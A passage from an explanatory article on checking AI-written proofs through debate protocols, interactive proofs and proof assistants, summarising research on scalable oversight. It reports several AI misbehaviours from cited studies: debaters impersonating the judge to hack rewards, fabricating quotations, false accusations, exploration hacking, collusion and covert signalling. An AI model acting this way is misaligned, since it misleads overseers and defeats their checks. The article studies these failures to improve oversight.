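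This evidence comes from one small group working on a few problems, and it includes no success rates. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, the evidence shows that people can construct such arguments about icebergs, in plain English and without cryptography. The group avoided questions that needed much mathematical working, partly because they were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics.

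One commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate begins. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works and is close to how they would run a debate in practice, but it limits debate to arguments short enough to write out. Debaters with polynomial time can then support only conclusions in the complexity class MA, for which a prover can write a polynomial-length proof and a checker that may toss coins can verify it. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues had proved debate can reach with computationally unlimited debaters.

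Much of mathematics fits into MA, but informal proofs have gaps. When an author writes that a lemma follows "by a standard argument", the reader has to trust that the author could expand the step on request. If a long AI-written proof contains hundreds of such steps, and each expands into more such steps, the critic has to play the recursive game again.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the recursion, but Bob now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error that has since been fixed. The guarantees below are from the version revised in July 2026.

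The debate goes like this:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states the probability that it is true. Alice gets a small initial reward, which is larger the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob states a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
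4. The judge works out what these probabilities imply for the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses in proportion.
5. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate continues about that subclaim from step 2, for higher stakes.
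6. After *d* levels, the claim in dispute is small enough for people to judge, and the judge compares Bob's probability with their answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and she supports it with ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0. He gives the first subclaim a probability of 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first is true, the third 7/8 if the first two are true, and so on, down to 0 for the last if all the others are true. These probabilities express his belief that exactly one subclaim is false, so they are consistent with the 0 he gave the whole claim, and Alice earns nothing from the comparison in step 4.

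Alice now has to pick a subclaim, and Bob has given each one a 90 per cent chance of being true. If she says that this is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. One time in ten she will pick the false subclaim and lose 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. In the older game Bob would have lost this debate because he couldn't point to the false subclaim. Here Alice has to find it, and she doesn't know which one it is either.

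The protocol must also protect an honest Alice from a Bob who doubts everything a little. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 100 subclaims all being true, but Bob gives it only a 20 per cent chance of being true. To be consistent, he must believe there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one subclaim is false, and he can spread that doubt over the subclaims at 0.8 per cent each. Each of his subclaim estimates is then almost right, so Alice can't catch him in a large error on any of them.

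*Stability* prevents this, as in the caffeine review, but now it must hold at every level of the argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities shift the conclusion's probability by at most ρε, so ρ plays the role that *K* played in that review. With ρ = 4, Bob can be 80 points wrong about the conclusion only if he is at least 20 points wrong about some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, and the stakes are now four times as high, so Bob loses as much for a 20-point error as he would have lost for an 80-point error one level earlier. His error can shrink by a factor of four at each level, but the stakes rise by the same factor, and in the end people give the true answer.

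Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things, here in terms of a final round in which the most that either side can win is 1:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable at every level, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however powerful Bob is.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below *s*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *s* is the share of questions that she answers correctly. His computing power need not be much greater than hers, though it grows as η shrinks.

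Soundness does not require stability, so Alice can't win with a false claim by making her argument unstable. But she may fail to win with a true claim if every argument for it is unstable.

The soundness guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so it is much less useful for deciding whether to publish one particular proof than for predicting how training ought to turn out. "Not much greater" also understates Bob's computing power. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice earns 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that to make any difference. Bob's size grows with 1/η², and that factor alone is more than 16 million. His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small.

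Finally, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely, finds a test based on Alice's behaviour that can tell his probabilities from the truth, corrects them, and repeats. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure because each correction requires the true answers, so training would have to find Bob in some other way.

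### Barnes's objections

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied in the comments. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Barnes thought the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to also accept the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new protocol made this possible for the examples in the 2020 post.

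Irving agreed with Barnes. He added that the debate experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that his group hoped to run more studies with human participants and build datasets to test for obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, wondered whether Barnes was worried that the mere existence of a small Bob is too weak a result to matter in practice.

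Another reader asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct". Nearly all mathematical proofs are of this kind. Irving did not dispute Barnes's answer, and replied that the theorem also requires the argument to be compact and Alice to know the correct answer to each of her subclaims.

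At that time, the definition of stability required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion, which a proof can't satisfy. The revised definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, so a proof qualifies if ρ is large enough. Barnes's objection therefore becomes one about how many resources the debate needs.

A third commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes two similar systems, so Bob knows what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, she may well find arguments that he can't defend against.

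### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, an AI system has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. People would accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject supported it, and Alice says that most do.

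Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching an error is at least 17/66, or about 1/4. After ten such checks, it is about 95 per cent.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, a single wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random then has only a 1/50 chance of finding the error, and Bob has to check them all to be sure. The protocol lets him object instead that her argument is too fragile, and she then loses at once. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgement, because an argument about such a question shouldn't rest on one piece of evidence.

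They measure fragility by *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses the conclusion. Bob gives every subclaim a weight so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the sensitivity, ρ. In the first case any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. (For exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, ρ is 4.) In the second case each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. This is the same ρ as in the revised definition of stability, under which an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

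In each round of the protocol, Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob computes the sensitivity, and if it exceeds an agreed limit, he wins. Otherwise he picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate moves on to that one. After *d* levels, a person judges the claim they have reached.

If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse her conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. The weights in the block add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at the next level, where the wrong answer is the new claim. Over *d* levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, and if he repeats the debate somewhat more than ρ^*d* times, he is almost certain to catch her.

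With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument has 970,299 parts at the bottom level. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, and 191 debates are enough to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn what people think only by asking them one question at a time. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* answers. This holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree of subclaims. With fewer answers, the checker must leave some sensitive block almost unexamined. Reversing the true answers in that block would reverse the conclusion, and the checker would hardly ever notice.

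The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee about the players' strategies than prover-estimator debate does. The older guarantee concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then picks the best reply. The Bob who defeats a dishonest Alice is tailored to that Alice, so training has to adapt him again whenever it changes her. In the new protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, one that a player can follow whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument beats every Bob, and the same random sampling works against every dishonest Alice. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, which a decision about a single proof requires.

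Bob doesn't have to understand the subject. He needs to know how the subclaims combine and to have a source of random numbers. This makes the guarantee easy to trust, but it also means an expert Bob gains nothing from his expertise.

### Proofs are as fragile as arguments can be

Li and colleagues calculate that a claim requiring all of its *n* subclaims to be true has sensitivity *n*. The implications for mathematics follow from their definitions.

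A deductive proof establishes its theorem only if all *q* steps hold, and Alice says they all do. Reversing any one of her answers breaks the proof, so each step is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, which makes the sensitivity *q*. No other way of combining *q* subclaims can be more sensitive, because a weight of 1 on every subclaim always satisfies the conditions.

Over *d* levels, the factor ρ^*d* is therefore *q*^*d*, the number of elementary steps in the fully expanded proof. If a proof splits into ten parts at each of six levels, it has a million elementary steps. If only one of them is wrong, a random descent reaches it one time in a million, so Bob might as well examine every step. Alice can't reduce this factor by splitting the proof into halves instead, because that lowers ρ to 2 but raises the number of levels to 20, and 2²⁰ is again about a million. If the rules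 limit ρ to 4, she immediately loses with any correct proof that rests on five lemmas at once.

None of this increases how much the judge must read. Li and colleagues note that cross-examination can leave people with only one question to answer, but the total work remains proportional to *q*^*d*.

This is manageable for a proof that exists in full, because an AI critic can read all million steps, or all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, without sampling. It becomes a problem when the expanded argument is too long for anyone to write. For example, an argument that splits into ten parts at each of 18 levels has 10¹⁸ steps.

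### Three possible ways out

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed redundancy as a remedy. They showed that if every claim at the bottom of an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote over the evidence makes the argument stable in their original sense. The construction goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It protects against scattered errors, such as occasional slips by human judges.

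Redundancy does not make a proof less sensitive in Li and colleagues' sense. Suppose a theorem needs ten lemmas, each with three separate proofs, and a lemma counts as established if at least two of its proofs are right. Any two proofs of the same lemma form a sensitive block, so each proof gets a weight of 1/2. There are 30 proofs, so the sensitivity is 15, compared with 10 if each lemma had only one proof. Redundancy makes Bob's work harder here, because Alice may be wrong about two proofs of one lemma and right about everything else.

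A second proof of the whole theorem doesn't shorten the search either, because Bob still has to check one of the proofs completely to rule out errors in both. But it can raise his confidence in the theorem, which can be false only if both proofs contain an error. If each proof has a one in ten chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that their protocol doesn't check whether pieces of evidence are independent, and that someone has to establish this by other means. That would be hard for two proofs from the same AI system, which may have misread the same definition twice.

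A more promising solution is a critic that knows enough to find the flaw without searching. Suppose a proof relies on the lemma that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. It holds for *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If Bob tries 40, he can go straight to this lemma and ignore the rest of the proof. If he could judge every statement in the six-level proof as easily, he would need to look at ten statements on each level, or 60 in all, instead of a million.

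The lower bound doesn't exclude this, because it applies only to checkers that have to ask about every elementary step they want to know about. According to Barnes's comment, a protocol that used such knowledge would have to accept a long argument if the debaters could easily tell which part contained a flaw if there were one, and reject it if they couldn't. For example, someone who understands primality tests can quickly see whether a proposed lemma about them is right, but nobody can see which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Li and colleagues leave open whether any protocol can take advantage of a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice.

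Until someone finds such rules, a critic's silence is evidence that a proof is correct only to the extent that the critic would have noticed a flaw in it, which is hard to know in advance. Mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years, as Barnes and Christiano point out, even though experts had read them.

The surest way to catch flaws that neither debater can find is to have a program check every step. Sensitivity matters because it determines how many questions a checker has to ask, and people answer slowly. The kernel of a proof assistant is so fast that sampling is unnecessary, even for a proof as long as the Riemann one.

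A proof assistant also requires Alice to write out every step, so she can't use obfuscation, which depends on getting credit for unwritten steps. For example, she can't get it to accept that RSA-2048 is prime by promising to expand whichever range Bob picks. She would have to list every failed division, which would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, one of them false. Bob can supply a formal proof of manageable length that the number is composite, consisting of a proof that the primality test works and a record of the calculation.

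But somebody has to write all those steps first, and many of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 did not include them.

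## What debate assumes of the debaters, and proofs with a single prover

Anyone who wants to rely on an AI-written proof that has no formal version needs reasons to believe that a critic would have found and reported a flaw. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that those reasons rest on the assumptions that the two AI systems have the same computational abilities, that their incentives really make them debate, and that one of them tells the truth. They doubt that these assumptions are realistic and look for ways to do without the second AI system.

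### Equally able debaters

The usual argument for the first assumption is that Alice and Bob are the same model. Irving and colleagues proposed training a single system against copies of itself, so that Bob improves whenever Alice does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model learned to solve the problems as Alice and to criticise the solutions as Bob, and a weaker model was the judge. In preliminary experiments with a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained, the results were no better than with no critic.

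But one model can be better at one role than at the other. Obfuscated arguments show that a flaw can be easy to produce even when neither debater can find it. Persuading the judge is another separate skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob alone, with the correct answers available, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

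Whether the critic is more capable than the judge may matter as much as whether it matches the prover. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and then, as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they let the proposer defend its answer without a critic. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

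In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, by tens of percentage points, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. So a critic can make a judge less thorough without improving its verdicts.

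Five pairs is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They later added mathematics problems and, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), described the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability for the judge. Either version suggests a simple test to run before relying on a critic. A developer can use problems with known answers to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

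### A reward for winning

If Alice's gain is Bob's loss, Bob gains nothing by overlooking her mistakes. This works only if the reward governs what the debaters do, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. In some runs Bob started with instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and in others with instructions to make the strongest case against Alice. By the end of training he behaved the same way in both and hardly ever conceded. In another experiment Alice had instructions to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode those too, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without them.

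A new difficulty arises if Bob always objects, because his objections are then weak evidence of a flaw and he is never silent when a proof is correct. In cross-examination, a false accusation loses because the judge can check the accused step. Here, however, Bob received whatever share of the judge's votes Alice did not get. When her solution was right, conceding earned him almost nothing, while quibbling about the wording of the problem sometimes earned him a little.

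Rewarding a debater for winning also rewards it for misleading the judge. When Alice trained without a critic, she learned *reward hacking* (raising her reward without doing the task better) by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments, and her accuracy later fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob as critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

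The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability is more useful, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

But Bob exploited the judge as well. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every game, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left him little room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, he made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

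Another obstacle to applying these results to research mathematics is that the judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right. A solution with bad reasoning and a lucky answer counted as correct, but the reasoning is what matters in a research-level proof.

It is also unclear how much Bob's training contributes. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with a method that takes less compute. It generated many solutions and critiques for each question and favoured those that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic often kept Alice from merely pleasing the judge, but favouring the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of the fixed critics at DeepMind. The group tested only 28 questions, and it suggests that its method may put too little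 pressure on Alice for a better Bob to make a difference.

The assumption fails altogether if the debaters cooperate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge, and that simple forms of debate assume they won't.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

Lying is arguably harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. But judges have biases and limited patience, so they may find it easier to believe a falsehood than to follow its refutation.

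The first good evidence on debate came from experiments with people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. In each debate, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. Many of the debaters came from a university debating team. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time. Judges answered more accurately with debate, and the debate sessions were about a third shorter.

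In 46 per cent of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skill should reduce mistakes of the first kind and increase those of the second.

Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after models were trained to win debates, but that training consultants brought no such gain.

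Much of this research hid a text from the judge, so some of the benefit may have come from quotations from it rather than the arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, and debate did better on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

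The judge of a long proof is somewhere between one who can read the whole text and one who can't see it. This judge can open any page but doesn't have time to read them all, so a quotation from page 300 may help as much as a quotation from a story the judge can't see.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three short turns. The researchers also ran the debates with language models as judges.

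| Study | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% (before the debate) | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% (before the debate) | 79.0% |

The human judges in the second row gained 16 points, while those who heard only a consultant gained nothing. Still, each question had two possible answers, so 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but most of the other AI judges did not gain much either.

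One of Carro and colleagues' findings counts directly against the idea that truth has an advantage. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a debate before deciding, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. The effect was reversed in panels made up of different models.

Overall, honest debaters seem to have an advantage when the judge can check what they point to. This is more encouraging for proofs with small steps than for proofs in which each step takes a specialist a day to check.

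### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight deteriorates as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player with rating *G* beats one with rating *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They rated models for general ability and separately for their skill in four games that pit an overseer against a system trying to get past it. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the overseer's chances of success as follows:

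- 51.7 per cent in debate, where the overseer is the judge
- 13.5 per cent in Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden traitor
- 10.0 per cent in a search for hidden backdoors in computer code
- 9.4 per cent in a simulation of an AI system trying to escape

At this gap, debate adds almost nothing over random guessing. It looks by far the safest of the games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. The estimates already assume the best number of stages of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next.

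These results come from early-2025 models with no debate training, in free-form debates mostly about general knowledge. Cross-examination should hold up better, because the size of the step the judge has to check does not depend on how clever the debaters are.

A longer debate may also compensate for a weak judge. In their training study, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. When Alice could rebut Bob's critique, her accuracy came close to its level under the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their models, found that rebuttals made no measurable difference.

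### From an equilibrium to a trained system

Most theorems about debate describe an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only their own. Training changes a model in small steps towards a higher reward, and it may stop at a pair of strategies that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose Alice makes mistakes only in definitions and Bob checks only arithmetic. Checking the arithmetic a little more carefully doesn't help Bob, so his training may stall, even though he would win if he read the definitions. This is a *local* equilibrium, and the theorems don't guarantee that either debater is honest in it.

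The difference is central to a safety case that Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, sketched in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, in this instance AI research inside a company, with the system confined to an isolated data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
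2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays within ε while the system is in use, because the training continues.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot lead to unacceptable outcomes.

Theorems about debate protocols support the second claim, provided that the human answers are good enough and the arguments are stable, but they give much less support to the first. A reward that has levelled off suggests a local equilibrium, but UK AISI considers the step from a local to a global equilibrium a major gap. Its main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument that he does not want people to know about.

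One possible test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back a better way to play. Kenton and colleagues ran a weaker check of this kind by playing versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40 per cent of the training, neither side improved consistently, which is decent evidence that the training had settled. But every opponent came from the same run, so the check doesn't show how Alice would fare against a very different critic. The dominant-strategy protocol of Li and colleagues makes honesty the right strategy against every opponent, but a debater still has to learn it in training.

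The fourth claim is hard to apply to published mathematics. An error rate of 1 per cent may be harmless when people test each suggestion before using it. Among the 722 papers that OpenAI released in one day, it would mean about seven wrong papers, and nobody would know which. For important outputs, UK AISI suggests training a separate checker, holding several debates about the same paper and using the paper only if it passes every time. This helps to the extent that the debates do not all miss the same error. The institute does not think its sketch can yet support a strong argument for safety.

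### Interactive proofs

Using a single prover removes the need to assume that two debaters are equal or that one of them is honest. In an *interactive proof*, which theorists introduced in 1985, a verifier with limited time questions one powerful prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition, which requires the protocol to be complete and sound with high probability.

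Random questions protect the verifier from a dishonest prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier cover exactly PSPACE (IP = PSPACE). So one prover can achieve as much as two debaters, at least for ordinary computations.

The main idea is to turn logic into arithmetic. For example, the formula "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four combinations of truth values. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it becomes the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, whose values for the four combinations add up to 3. Suppose a prover claims that the total is 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 is kept.

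1. The verifier asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The honest answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send a different line, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 37. The prover's line gives 75, but the true value is 38. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the chance that the random number hides the lie is at most 1 in 101.
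3. The verifier asks for *g*(37, *y*) as a formula in *y*. Its values at 0 and 1 now have to add up to 75. The honest answer, 37 − 36*y*, gives only 38, so the prover must lie again.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y* and calculates *g*(37, *y*) without help. This exposes the lie unless the two lines happen to meet at that point.

The prover succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and a larger prime number.

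### Why human judgement breaks the method

In the last step, the verifier calculates *g* at *x* = 37, a value that represents neither true nor false. This is easy when *g* is a formula but makes no sense when its values are a person's judgments. A referee can judge whether Lemma 0 follows and whether Lemma 1 follows, but has no judgment to give at point 37 on the line through those two answers.

A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, but Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate does, because the judge can put the disputed question to the oracle.

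Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can get around this for every computation. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, a person must approve each one, and the conclusion holds only if all of them pass. If one step fails but the prover claims it passes, the prover can send exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that step were fine. The verifier can then detect the lie only by asking about that step. As with the conference schedule, a few random checks will probably miss it unless a critic says where to look.

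### Where one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues found two kinds of computation for which a single prover is enough. One is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false result, the prover has to misreport more than that fraction of the answers, which spot checks can catch.

In one version, the prover commits to all the questions and answers by sending a short fingerprint of them. It then proves that the result follows from them, and the verifier asks the oracle a few of the questions. If ε is 1 per cent, 299 random checks catch a lie with 95 per cent probability, whether the computation uses ten thousand answers or a billion.

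This protocol assumes that a cheating prover has only polynomial time, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε. Against a prover with unlimited computing power, the general protocol needs roughly *d*/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and a security parameter. Here *d* is the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

A deductive proof is not robust, because one wrong step can be fatal. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Redundancy helps little here, as with the lemmas that each had three proofs. With five readers for each of 1,000 steps, three false answers about the same step can still overturn the result, so ε is only 1/2,500, and 1/ε is larger than the number of steps.

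The other kind of computation uses an oracle that is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier can evaluate it at points that don't correspond to real questions, as in the example with *x* = 37, so it needs only one oracle query. Any database can be put into this form. For example, if record 0 contains 5 and record 1 contains 8, the line 5 + 3*x* passes through both. But someone has to supply reliable values of the polynomial at the other points, and there is no obvious way to do that for a referee's opinions.

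*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds a third possibility, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer so that the prover cannot misreport it. A single prover can then convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that uses the oracle. For example, referees could sign every step they accept. This saves the verifier time, but the referees still have to answer every question once, and the verifier has to trust the signers.

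A formal proof avoids the problem because checking it is an ordinary computation that needs no human answers. Cryptographers have long known how a single prover can use a very short message to convince a verifier that such a check would succeed.

Other researchers train models to take part in interactive proofs. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum developed *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed verifier. The verifier is sound against every possible prover, while the model has to succeed only on average over the questions. Hammond and Adam-Day also train the verifier, for tasks such as deciding whether code does what an informal description asks. This avoids designing the verifier's questions by hand, but a low error rate on training examples doesn't guarantee soundness against every prover.

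### What a correct verdict does not control

A debater can be honest, win, and still influence what else the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a claim usually has many correct arguments, and that the debater chooses which to present and in what order.

Holland and colleagues analyse the protocol from the caffeine review, in which the prover states a probability at each step. The judge tolerates small errors, so the prover can make its probabilities slightly too high or too low without losing. A prover that always shifts them in the same direction can signal something unrelated to the question. Each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy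 they studied but gives the verifier more work, and it does not make the transcript confidential.

A prover may want the judge to learn nothing except that the claim is true, and a proof that achieves this is called *zero-knowledge*. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations with an oracle have no such proof, even if the judge is allowed to work for much longer than the computation takes.

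In one example, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, and wants to keep its structure secret. Suppose no such molecule exists. A cheating company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest company. A verifier who never asks the laboratory about that molecule cannot notice the difference. To be safe, the verifier has to ask about it, which requires submitting its structure.

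A debate does not help keep the secret. If both debaters know it, the dishonest one can reveal it. Chiesa and colleagues show that if only the honest one knows it, the opponent or the judge can still recover it in some cases, even when everyone follows the rules.

Before publishing its proof of a theorem, an AI company might want to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has one. This is possible in principle for a formal proof, because checking it involves no oracle. If people must approve the steps of an informal proof, the company may have to show them those steps.

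## When a proof assistant decides

The *kernel*, the small core of a proof assistant, checks every step of a formal proof and then accepts or rejects the proof, so no person has to approve the steps.

### What the kernel checks

The kernel never sees the text that a person or an AI system types into a Lean file. A much larger program, the *elaborator*, first turns that text into a *proof term*, an expression with every detail filled in. Lean's logic is a type theory, which means that every expression has a type, just as 5 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example:

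```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

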